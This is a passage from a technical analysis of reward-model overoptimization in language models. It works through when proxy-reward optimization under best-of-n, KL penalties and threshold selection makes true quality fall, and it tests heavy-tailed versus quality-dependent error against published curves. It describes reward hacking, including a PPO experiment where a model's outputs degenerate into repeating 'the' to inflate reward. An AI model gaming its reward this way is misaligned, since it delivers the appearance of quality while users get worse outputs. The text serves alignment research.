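Student's t with ν = 30 still has a power-law tail, so gold reward must eventually return to the baseline. But at n = 512 the factor n^(−1/ν) has fallen only to 0.81, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. An error with ν = 30 exceeds √30 times its scale about 3 times in a million, so the rule of thumb puts the peak somewhere around n = 300,000. Within 512 samples, such an error is practically normal. For an experimenter, how small ν is and how far the optimization goes therefore matter more than whether the distribution is technically heavy-tailed.

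Better proxies delayed the decline but did not prevent it. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the drop at n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of gold reward. For ν = 6 at a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02 standard deviations, which an experiment on a few hundred prompts could easily miss.

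The distribution of gold reward also matters. Gui and colleagues found 17 declines in 54 settings when gold reward was normally distributed, compared with 24 when it was uniformly distributed. The normal distribution has no maximum, and the theorem does not cover it.

### Optimization with a KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a KL penalty protects against heavy-tailed error. In their first theorem, they prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

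The proof works by making very large errors slightly more common. Suppose the error X satisfies P(X > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, and a new policy raises the share of responses with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion under the base policy to 1%. Those errors average 1,500, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15, while the KL divergence from the base policy is 0.15 nats. If instead one response in 100,000 has an error above a million, the gain is the same and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 15 would take at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats.

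Errors of size t need to occur with a frequency proportional to only 1/t to raise the mean by a fixed amount. The KL divergence this requires is roughly that frequency times the logarithm of the factor by which such errors become more common. For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required KL divergence goes to zero as t increases.

A second theorem shows that if the gold reward V is light-tailed, any policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy has nearly the same average gold reward. Together, the two results imply that a policy can have enormous proxy reward and almost no improvement in gold reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Neither result requires independence. A third theorem extends the argument to language models, which pick one token at a time. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, Kwa and colleagues can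 choose the distribution over whole responses first and then derive the next-token probabilities that produce it.

For light-tailed and independent error they prove the opposite. If V is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, average gold reward under the best penalized policy grows without bound as the penalty shrinks. The formula for exponential tilting gives a quick argument. The weight on a response is

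exp(λU) = exp(λV) · exp(λX).

If the error is independent of the gold reward V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V, so that average cancels when the weights are rescaled. As long as these averages are finite, the average gold reward is E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)], which never falls as λ grows. If V is standard normal, the average gold reward equals λ.

This cancellation creates a difficulty for the heavy-tailed explanation that doesn't arise with best-of-n. If X is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ, and the penalized problem has no best policy. If reward has a finite maximum, as in any real language model, the average is finite and the cancellation applies. Independent error would then slow the rise of gold reward per nat, but it could not make gold reward fall under exact tilting. Gold reward can fall when the policy concentrates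 on a few overrated responses, because so few responses can't cover the full range of quality, and error and quality are no longer independent among them.

Training may not find the extreme policies. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also do well on the penalized objective, and that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. They think proxy reward and KL divergence will more likely grow together, in which case gold reward could grow too. They are less optimistic about training that holds KL near a fixed target. Their informal argument is that once proxy reward is very high, an optimizer gains more by letting the quality of ordinary responses fall than by producing extreme responses less often.

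They also produced the failure deliberately by training a language model with 1 billion parameters by PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true quality and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that PPO can find a heavy tail when one exists, at least when the size of the reward isn't limited. It doesn't test independent error, because the bonus depended on a visible feature of the text.

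Best-of-n avoids the extreme version of this failure because it can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that if the tail of the proxy reward falls like exp(−t^θ), best-of-n raises the average proxy reward no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). For the same class of rewards, it shows that proxy reward also stays bounded under a limit on Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but gives more weight to large increases in probability. These bounds apply only to the proxy reward, so they don't rule out a slow decline in gold reward.

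### Selection above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also analysed a simpler optimizer, which picks at random among responses whose proxy reward is at least t. Here they assume that the error X and the gold reward V are independent. If X has a well-behaved heavy tail, and the tail of V is lighter by somewhat more than a factor of t, then average gold reward returns to the baseline as t grows.

The proof splits the values of V into ranges. For moderate V, the tail of X is so flat near t that every value of V has almost the same chance of passing the threshold, so selection leaves the distribution of V almost unchanged. Passing with a very large V, or with V and X both fairly large, is much less likely than passing with one huge error, so those ranges contribute almost nothing.

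Gold reward instead grows without bound if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero as t increases, as it does for normal error, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues compare responses with V below some level c to responses with V above c + 1. A response in the lower group needs at least one more unit of error to pass the threshold than one in the upper group, and that extra unit becomes vanishingly unlikely as the threshold rises. The lower group's share of the selected responses therefore approaches zero for any c.

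An earlier blog post on these theorems, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, shows that under independence, selecting responses above a threshold can't push average gold reward below the baseline, because a better response is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, so a gold curve that ends clearly below the baseline is evidence against independence. For instance, if poor responses have more widely spread errors than good ones, best-of-n can do worse than random selection even when the errors are normally distributed, as Gui and colleagues show.

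In a critical review published with the post, the reviewer calls independence implausible because a proxy can track quality in familiar situations and lose all connection with it elsewhere. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Kwa and colleagues themselves write that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

### From limits to curves

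The theorems about KL penalties establish that certain policies exist, and those about thresholds describe the limit as t goes to infinity, so neither set gives a curve at a finite amount of optimization. To get one, a researcher must specify the full distributions of gold reward and error, and reasonable choices give very different curves.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 65,536, about 10 nats, with 100 trials at each n. They drew gold rewards with a standard deviation of 2 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. With normal error, gold reward rose throughout. They also tried log-normal error and two versions of Student's t, each with two distributions of gold reward. In five of these six combinations, gold reward peaked at around n = 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, where both distributions were Student's t, it peaked near the largest n. With errors from the Lévy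 distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, gold reward never rose clearly above the baseline.

The tail of gold reward can delay or prevent the decline. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both the goal and the error power-law tails, the measure was an excellent guide under strong selection if the goal's tail was heavier, but eventually became harmful if the error's was. In their example, the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, and the harm appeared only once selection had narrowed to about the top one in 4 million candidates. Best-of-n would need millions of samples per prompt to select that strongly.

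## Testing the heavy-tailed prediction against the curves

The fall in gold reward already rules out one simple account of the errors. Gao and colleagues considered a proxy equal to the gold reward V plus independent noise X, and asked what gold reward to expect at a given proxy score u. If V and X are both normal with mean zero, the answer is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward, so gold reward has to rise whenever proxy reward does. They also proved that the formula holds approximately when V is normal and X stays within a narrow range. Since gold reward fell in their experiments, they concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides independent noise contributed to the fall.

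We can infer more from a decline in gold reward under best-of-n, because independent normal or Laplace error cannot cause one, whatever the distribution of gold reward. The error must either be independent with some other distribution, which could be any heavy-tailed one, or depend on gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attributed the β term in their formulas mostly to distribution shift, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve to independent noise. When a reader of their online summary doubted that the two effects separate so neatly, Gao and colleagues replied that noise can be separated cleanly if it meets the assumptions of their proof, but that the separation is less clear for the rest. Independent heavy-tailed noise doesn't meet those assumptions and would add to the decline that β describes, so a positive β is not evidence of distribution shift in particular.

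Three further tests compare the heavy-tailed prediction with the curves. They are new, unpublished derivations from the theory, except where a source is named.

### A floor at the base policy's level

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that ending up no better than the base policy is hardly a catastrophe. One of the post's authors replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", where a model completely loses an earlier skill. If reward error is independent of true quality, an optimizer also can't do worse on average than the base policy, as long as it gives higher-scoring responses at least as much weight as lower-scoring ones. Selection above a threshold and best-of-n both meet this condition.

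Let w(U) be the weight that the optimizer gives to a response with proxy reward U, and suppose that w never falls as U rises. For best-of-n, w(U) = n·F(U)^(n−1), where F(U) is the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than U. For exponential tilting, w(U) = exp(λU). For selection above a threshold, w is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. As long as the averages are finite,

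optimized gold reward − baseline = Cov(V, w(U)) / E[w(U)].

If X is independent of V, responses with gold reward v have an average weight of h(v) = E[w(v + X)]. Raising v raises every score v + X, so h never falls. The covariance of V with w(U) equals its covariance with h(V), which can be written using a second, independent draw V′ from the same distribution:

Cov(V, h(V)) = ½ E[(V − V′)(h(V) − h(V′))].

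The two factors in the product never have opposite signs, so the covariance can't be negative and gold reward can't end below the baseline. Gui and colleagues use the same inequality in their proof that normal error never causes a decline.

This argument doesn't depend on the tail of X. It requires independence only within each prompt, because if no prompt ends below its own baseline, the average can't either. It also works if the proxy equals any positive constant times V, plus independent error, so a mistake in putting the two rewards on a common scale doesn't matter. The argument requires only that a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any given proxy score. If best-of-n ends below the baseline, there must be some proxy score that worse responses are more likely to exceed than better ones.

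Gui and colleagues found a few reward models that choose worse programs than random selection does. In those cases the error can't be independent of quality, whether or not its tail is heavy. Around 400 prompts would be enough to check whether any of Gao and colleagues' curves ended 0.1 standard deviations below the random-selection baseline, if the winners' gold rewards vary by about one standard deviation.

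The test is weaker for PPO, which can change a policy in ways unrelated to the proxy score. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes increase the KL divergence without improving either reward. Exponential tilting, which reweights the base policy's responses by proxy reward, gives the highest possible proxy reward for its KL divergence. In their experiments, the unpenalized PPO runs behind the main curves got lower proxy reward than penalized runs at the same divergence, so they were not exact tilts of the base policy and the floor doesn't apply to them.

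An author of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argued that reinforcement learning and selection overoptimized at the same relative rate in Gao and colleagues' data, so we should by default assume that training does about as well as selection. Gold reward plotted against proxy reward looks similar for the two methods, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the rewards and reached a higher peak. A fall below the baseline under PPO, as probably happened to Stiennon and colleagues' most heavily optimized summaries, is thus some evidence of dependent error, but damage from training could also explain it.

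### The shape of the decline

Under independent power-law error, what is left of the gain at large n is proportional to n^(−1/ν). The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so n is about e^(d² + 1), and the late part of the gold curve follows

gain ∝ exp(−d²/ν).

This function bends upwards once d exceeds √(ν/2), so its decline slows as it approaches the baseline. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), the decline keeps getting steeper.

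Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct and the error follows Student's t with ν = 3 and a scale of 1. Gold reward then peaks at n = 11, where 73% of winning answers are correct, a gain of 0.23 over the base policy. The last column gives the gain under Gao and colleagues' formula if the curve peaks at the same n.

| n | d | Gain left, error with ν = 3 | Gain left, best-of-n formula |
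|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.22 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 70% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 37% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 18% | −82% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 10% | −153% |

The curves are almost identical up to n = 100 and very different by n = 1,000. An experimenter who didn't know the peak in advance would fit α and β to the data, and the difference would then appear only at larger n. With α = 0.33 and β = 0.125, the formula stays within about 0.02 of the heavy-tailed curve up to n = 1,000. At n = 60,000, it predicts a gain of −0.21 when the true gain is +0.02, an error about as large as the gain at the peak.

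Gao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they extended their curves to n = 60,000. Their formula successfully predicted the extended curves, which would be surprising if simple power-law error with a small ν had caused an early peak. But this evidence is limited, because they show the result in a plot without reporting the prediction error, and they didn't compare their formula with one that levels off.

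The test also has little power for proxies that peak late. A curve that follows the formula and peaks at n = 1,000 loses only 9% of its gain by n = 60,000. In the example above, Student's t error would produce a peak that late only if ν were about 14, and that curve would also decline little over the same range. Any smooth curve bends downwards near its peak, and a few hundred prompts would not be enough to tell which formula describes the bend.

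A rare heavy-tailed component can also produce a decline that gets steeper over a wide range of n. In the earlier example of an enormous bonus for one response in 1,000, the decline keeps getting steeper until after n = 1,000, when about half the gain is gone. If only one response in 100,000 gets the bonus, the peak moves from about n = 130 to around n = 7,000, and the decline is still getting steeper at n = 60,000. The frequency of such bonuses could also differ between prompts, which would spread the decline of the averaged curve over a wider range of n. So a decline that gets steeper is evidence against error with the same power-law distribution for every response, but not against heavy tails in general.

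### How fast the winning proxy score grows

The proxy scores provide another test. If the error has a power-law tail that falls like t^(−ν) and gold reward has a lighter one, the proxy score of the best-of-n winner grows roughly as n^(1/ν). For tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), it grows roughly as (log n)^(1/θ). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* gives this same rate as an upper bound. These rates give the following growth between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000.

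| Upper tail of the proxy scores | Growth in the winning score |
|---|---|
| Normal (θ = 2) | 1.3-fold |
| Exponential (θ = 1) | 1.6-fold |
| exp(−√t) (θ = ½, heavy-tailed) | 2.5-fold |
| Power law, ν = 10 | 1.5-fold |
| Power law, ν = 5 | 2.3-fold |
| Power law, ν = 3 | 3.9-fold |

Over the same range d grows 1.3-fold, so normal tails predict a winning score proportional to d. A power-law tail with ν = 3 would be easy to recognize. With ν = 10, the winning score would grow about as fast as it does for an exponential tail, and with ν around 16 it would grow as fast as it does for a normal tail.

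*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a related limit for any optimization method, including reinforcement learning. If the base policy's proxy scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, proxy reward can grow at most in proportion to d. If the tails are exponential, it can grow at most in proportion to KL, or d².

Gao and colleagues report that under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, but they couldn't find a formula that fitted it well. For best-of-n, a straight line in d fitted badly because the curve was slightly concave. They also tried the formulas they had used for gold reward, with a much smaller β for best-of-n. When extended to higher KL, these formulas consistently underestimated proxy reward.

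The concavity is evidence against a small ν, because power-law growth, exp((d² + 1)/ν), curves upwards in d. Proxy reward grew faster than the formulas predicted, but this doesn't by itself imply heavy tails. The formulas bend downwards whenever β is positive, so they will also underestimate a curve that bends early and then becomes straight. Gao and colleagues noticed a bend at low KL, and a few outliers among very small reward models and datasets. The published description suggests light tails or a large ν, but to tell which, we would need the factor by which each proxy's reward grew between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000.

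On the riddle about something full of holes, the winning proxy's raw score rose 6%, from 0.897 at n = 1,000 to 0.953 at n = 30,000. With ν = 3, it would typically have about tripled. This prompt shows no sign of runaway scores, but one prompt and one small proxy can't establish a general pattern.

Kwa and colleagues suggested that their first theorem would straightforwardly explain Gao and colleagues' results if OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed error. But PPO evidently didn't find the policies the theorem describes, which get enormous proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, since proxy reward grew only about in proportion to d. The reward models' error could still have had heavy tails that PPO never reached, but then the theorem wouldn't explain the decline in gold reward.

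This test depends on the scale of the scores, whereas the floor and the shape of the decline under best-of-n do not. Suppose training compresses a reward model's high scores, so that the model outputs the logarithm of the sum of gold reward and a heavy-tailed error. Best-of-n would choose the same responses as it would without the compression, and gold reward would still return to the baseline, but the output scores would grow slowly. Slow growth is therefore evidence against heavy-tailed error in the output scores, but not against every reward model that ranks responses as if its errors were heavy-tailed.

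### What the curves leave open

Together, the curves make the simplest heavy-tailed account unlikely. In that account, independent error from a single power-law distribution with a small ν is added directly to gold reward. It predicts a decline that flattens and proxy scores that climb ever faster, and Gao and colleagues describe neither. Newer measurements don't support it either. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest gold reward on each curve grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a relation that accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. They compare reward optimization to choosing among independent normal variables with noisy comparisons. But their result concerns the height of the peaks and provides little information about what happens after them.

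A rare heavy-tailed component is harder to exclude because any finite experiment could miss it, but a component too rare to affect the measured part of a curve can't cause a decline there. If the rest of the error is normal or Laplace, and all the error is independent of quality, gold reward would never fall without the rare component. Gui and colleagues' bound limits how far this component can move the gold curve at each n. For gold reward to fall by 10% of its range by n = 1,000, at least one response in 20,000 must therefore have an error from the heavy-tailed component.

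Errors that common should be visible in the data. Aouad and colleagues' 128 prompts have 8,192 responses each, about a million in total, and around 50 of those would contain such an error. Very large errors would also show up early in the average proxy reward. If one response in 100,000 is overrated by 100 points, best-of-n at n = 1,000 picks such a response about 1% of the time. This adds about one point to average proxy reward but lowers gold reward by at most 1% of its range. To make gold reward decline without disturbing the proxy curve, the rare errors would have to be just large enough to lift a response above the best ordinary ones. Over the measured range, they would then behave much like a bounded, light-tailed bonus.

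The curves constrain dependent error far less. If the size or spread of the error varies with quality, gold reward can level off above the baseline, return to it, or fall below it, and proxy reward can still grow in proportion to d.

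## Declines without heavy tails

Gold reward can rise and then fall even when no error has a heavy tail, if the errors depend on quality in certain ways. For example, wrong answers may get more variable scores than right ones, a feature that the proxy rewards may stop helping beyond some point, or the proxy may rank the best responses in the wrong order. The calculations below are new and unpublished unless a source is named.

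### When wrong answers get more variable scores

Yano and colleagues study best-of-n on problems with checkable answers, where it succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The largest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m). As the number of samples grows, the standard deviations therefore come to matter more than the means.

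Going from one sample to two improves accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half of the time. With normal scores, this means that right answers have the higher mean. As n grows without limit, the group with the larger spread wins. Together, these two facts give four patterns:

| | Right answers vary more | Wrong answers vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises, then falls |
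| Wrong answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy falls |

For the case that rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues set the two approximate maxima equal and solve for n:

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviation of wrong answers is 0.3 larger, n* is about 259. n* is very sensitive to the difference in standard deviation. It falls to about 7 if the difference is 0.5 and rises to about 270,000 if the difference is 0.2.

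Yano and colleagues describe n* as the point where the best wrong answer's score matches the best right answer's, rather than as the exact optimum. They report that it agreed well with the peak in their simulations, but n* and the peak can be far apart. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are right, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. If V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error averages zero in both groups and differs only in spread. The last column of the table shows Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), for a curve with the same peak.

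| n | d | Winners that are right | Best-of-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.44 | 61% | 62% |
| 15 | 1.33 | 71% | 71% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 68% | 67% |
| 259 | 2.14 | 64% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 57% | 57% |
| 3,500 | 2.68 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 43% | 43% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 31% | 31% |

Accuracy peaks near n = 15 and loses a third of its gain by n = 259. It starts to fall once the winning answer typically scores above 2.45, where right answers are most common relative to wrong ones. About 5% of the base policy's answers score higher than that. The best wrong answers catch up at around n = 3,500, much later than √(2 log n) predicts, because that formula overestimates the largest of a few hundred normal draws by about half a standard deviation.

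The formula matches closely because accuracy is roughly a parabola in d. When the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with different spreads, the log odds that an answer scoring s is right are quadratic in s, here −0.24 + s − 0.204s², and the winning score grows roughly in proportion to d. The match must eventually fail, because the share of right answers can't fall below zero.

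This example also reproduces three features that the simplest heavy-tailed account has trouble explaining: gold reward ends below the baseline, its decline steepens over the measured range, and proxy scores grow slowly. A standard test of the proxy would give little warning, since the proxy ranks a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time.

Yano and colleagues turned n* into a rule for stopping early that doesn't require checked answers. They fit two normal distributions to the scores seen so far, assume that the one with the higher mean contains the right answers, and stop once n passes the estimated n*. They tested the rule with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on cases where drawing more samples eventually reduced accuracy. Ordinary best-of-n was right 16.3% of the time at n = 256 and 3.7% at n = 8,192. The stopping rule raised the second figure to 7.9%, recovering about a third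 of the loss. Stopping too late or errors in fitting the two distributions may explain why it didn't recover more. Across all problems, the rule made almost no difference at n = 8,192.

Wrong answers plausibly get more variable scores than correct ones, since an answer can be wrong in many ways, some easier for a reward model to detect than others. Yano and colleagues found this greater variability in most of the reward models they examined.

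### Spread matters more than quality at extreme scores

Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for gold rewards that can take many values. Suppose the error for a response with gold reward v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), and σ(v) is largest at a single value of v. As n grows, the gold reward of the response that best-of-n selects converges to that value, whether it is high or low.

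To see why, consider how likely a response with gold reward v is to reach a very high score s. It needs an error of s − v, and the log density of that error is

−(s − v)²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v) + constant = −s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + smaller terms.

The largest term grows as s² and depends only on the spread. Quality first appears in the term that grows as s. If every response has the same spread, the s² term is the same for all of them, so quality determines which ones reach the top. Even slight differences in spread eventually make the s² term dominate.

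The result describes a limit, but gold reward can start to fall within a few samples. Gui and colleagues simulated gold rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives a standard deviation of 1. They made the errors of the worst responses 7.4 times as wide as those of the best. The gold curve peaked at n = 4 when the correlation between proxy and gold reward was 0.5, and at n = 6, 12 and 32 when it was 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. By n = 512, gold reward had fallen 0.60 to 1.94 standard deviations from its peak. The largest drop exceeds 1.73, the greatest possible gain over a random response, so in that case best-of-n did worse than picking a response at random.

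At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, gold reward did not decline by n = 512, although the theorem implies that it eventually must. When Gui and colleagues reversed the pattern, giving the best responses the widest errors, gold reward was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. Whether gold reward declines therefore depends on which responses have the widest errors. Gold reward also kept rising up to n = 512 when the spread was proportional to the absolute value of gold reward, so that the best and worst responses had equally wide errors.

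### A feature that stops helping

A proxy can also fail without any random error. Suppose responses differ in one feature L, such as length or amount of detail, which has a standard normal distribution among the base policy's responses. More of it helps at first and hurts later:

V = aL − cL², with a and c positive.

The straight line that best predicts V from L has slope a, so a reward model that learned only this linear trend would give U = aL. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, the correlation between U and gold reward is 0.96. Gold reward rises with L until L = a/(2c) = 2.5, and only 0.6% of the base policy's responses exceed that value.

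Exponential tilting by exp(λU) turns the standard normal distribution of L into a normal distribution with mean m = λa and the same variance. The KL divergence between the two is m²/2, so m = √2·d. The average of aL − cL² is −c before tilting and am − c(m² + 1) after it. The gain in gold reward is therefore

am − cm² = √2·a·d − 2c·d².

This is exactly the form d(α − βd), with α = √2·a and β = 2c. For a = 1 and c = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 3.1 nats, 1.25 above the baseline, then returns to the baseline at 12.5 nats and keeps falling without limit.

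The error has a light tail. Once both rewards average zero under the base policy, the error is

X = U − V = c(L² − 1).

The tail of a squared standard normal variable falls slightly faster than exp(−x/2), so the probability of a very large error falls slightly faster than exp(−x/(2c)). Under exponential tilting, error that is independent of quality could never push gold reward below the baseline. Gold reward falls below the baseline here because the same feature determines both the error and the quality. Past L = 2.5, every increase in L raises the error and lowers the quality.

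The gain also declines under best-of-n, an optimizer for which Gao and colleagues fitted the parabola. The proxy ranks responses by L, so best-of-n picks the response with the largest L. The gain is 1.41 at n = 100, 1.32 at n = 1,000 and 0.81 at n = 60,000. With α = 1.45 and β = 0.376, the best-of-n formula stays within 0.02 of this curve from n = 2 to n = 60,000. Returning to the baseline would take several million samples.

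The example doesn't explain the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula, since exponential tilting gives a parabola here. But PPO isn't exact exponential tilting, and Gao and colleagues found that it used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the peak and to decline from it.

The same algebra works for any number of normally distributed features, as long as the proxy is linear in them and gold reward is quadratic. Tilting moves the average response along a straight line in feature space, and a quadratic function along a straight line is a parabola. Real gold rewards needn't be quadratic far from typical responses, but a smooth function is often close to quadratic over a moderate range, which may be why such a simple formula worked well up to 10 nats.

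### Extremal Goodhart and the β term

This example is a simple version of the explanation Gao and colleagues favour, in which the β term comes mostly from distribution shift. They call this extremal Goodhart, a term from Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, because the usual relation between proxy and goal fails at the extremes. They had seen their example of answer length in other experiments with the same kind of prompts, where optimized policies produced very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

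The feature example shows how little the training data might reveal about such a failure. For two responses with features L₁ and L₂, the difference in gold reward is

(L₁ − L₂)(a − c(L₁ + L₂)).

The linear proxy ranks a pair correctly unless L₁ + L₂ exceeds a/c, which is 5 in the example. Only about 2 random pairs in 10,000 have a sum that large. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons, and only about 18 comparisons in a set of that size would contradict the linear trend. The linear proxy would be 99.98% accurate on held-out pairs, but best-of-n would start to reduce quality at around n = 100.

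The example also lets us check Gao and colleagues' reading of the two coefficients, in which noise affects α and extremal Goodhart mostly determines β. If we add to the proxy an independent normal variable that is unrelated to quality and has the same variance as aL, half of the KL divergence goes into increasing that variable, so L shifts by d instead of √2·d. The coefficient α falls from 1.41 to 1, and β falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The peak has the same height but comes at 6.25 nats instead of 3.1. Noise therefore changes both coefficients, and a smaller β doesn't always mean that the proxy is more reliable at the extremes.

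Causes other than extremal Goodhart can also produce this curve. The algebra requires only that the proxy is linear and that true quality bends. The proxy may have missed the bend because of too little data, limited capacity or a systematic bias. Scores that vary more for wrong answers produce nearly the same parabola, so a good fit to d(α − βd) isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Misranking among the best responses

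In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) study which ranking mistakes do the most damage under exponential tilting. They define gold reward, V, as a response's quality rank among the base policy's responses, scaled to be uniform between 0 and 1, so a policy's average V is its win rate against the base policy. The proxy in their model has no noise, so it gives responses of equal quality the same score, but it may put the levels of quality in the wrong order. Its scores are also uniform between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1, which rules out heavy tails.

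Their theorem has two parts. The KL divergence depends only on the strength of the tilting, λ, because the distribution of proxy scores is the same however the proxy orders the responses. The average gold reward is

∫ Q(u) · λe^(λu)/(e^λ − 1) du, for u from 0 to 1,

where Q is the calibration curve. This is the counterpart of the best-of-n formula, with an exponential weight instead of n·u^(n−1). A response at the top of the proxy's ranking gets e^λ times the weight of one at the bottom, so mistakes near the top cost far more than mistakes lower down.

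Zhang and colleagues computed gold curves for several incorrect orderings. When the proxy reversed the order of the best responses, the win rate could be acceptable at small KL but collapsed as KL grew. When the proxy ranked the top 10% correctly and reversed the other 90%, the win rate soon approached the best possible. At a KL of 2.9 nats, the formula gives a win rate of 97% for this proxy and 98% for a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-reward responses, and that ranking those responses accurately is enough.

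How far the win rate falls depends on how many responses the proxy ranks in reverse order. If it reverses the top fraction c, the response with the highest proxy score is actually better than only a fraction 1 − c of the base policy's responses, so the win rate converges to 1 − c. With c = 10%, the win rate peaks at 92.5% at about 2.3 nats and then falls to 90%. With c = 50%, it peaks at 63% and falls to 50%, the base policy's level. It ends below that level only if the proxy reverses more than half of all responses. Reordering the top 10% in any other way can't push the limit below 90% either, because every response in that group is better than 90% of the base policy's output. A proxy that misranks only the best responses can therefore make a gold curve turn down, but can't make it fall far.

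The win rate falls far only if poor responses get top scores. Suppose a proxy moves the worst 1% of responses to the top of its ranking and otherwise keeps the correct order. It ranks 98% of random pairs correctly, including every pair of good responses, yet under strong tilting the win rate drops to about 1%. Ranking the best responses correctly therefore prevents a large drop only if the proxy also keeps bad responses out of the top. The exponential weight in the theorem depends on the proxy score, which can be high even for a poor response.

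Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea by training an 8-billion-parameter model with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that another language model checks. They improved the rubrics by asking GPT-4.1 what distinguished one very good response from another. The rubrics' agreement with the gold judge rose from 40% to 48% on pairs of strong responses and from 66% to 70% on pairs of weaker ones. On medical prompts, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 22% to 34%. The win rate peaked early and then fell quickly with the original rubrics, but declined late in training with the improved ones.

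These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the best responses, because accuracy improved on both kinds of pairs. Higher accuracy on strong pairs also didn't always come with a higher win rate. The rubrics with the highest accuracy on those pairs (49%) gave a lower medical win rate (31%) than the rubrics with 48% accuracy.

### Goodhart's law without independence

Most formal work on Goodhart's law assumes that error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and work out two cases. In both, an optimizer selects responses whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold.

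In one case, gold reward and error are jointly normal and may be correlated. The average gold reward then changes in proportion to the threshold, with slope

(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that gold reward varies more than the error. Under joint normality, the expected gold reward at a given proxy score is a straight line, and their assumption makes its slope positive, so gold reward grows without limit as selection strengthens. Among the selected responses, the correlation between proxy and gold reward shrinks towards zero. They call this benign Goodhart, because the proxy becomes less informative but gold reward keeps rising. Without their assumption, a strong enough negative correlation between gold reward and error would make the slope negative, and selection would lower gold reward from the start. Joint normality therefore can't produce a rise followed by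 a fall.

They summarize this case by saying that with light tails, "dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". That is true of jointly normal variables under their assumption, but not of light tails in general. Gold reward falls both in the example with more variable wrong answers and in the feature example. In the first, the errors are normal at each level of quality, but quality and error are not jointly normal. In the second, quality and error depend on the same normal variable, but not linearly.

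The other case combines an exponentially distributed gold reward, with mean 1, and an error that has a power-law tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi link the two so that worse responses tend to have larger errors. In terms of the tail index ν and the smallest possible error η, the probability that a response with gold reward v has an error above x is

exp(−v((x/η)^ν − 1)).

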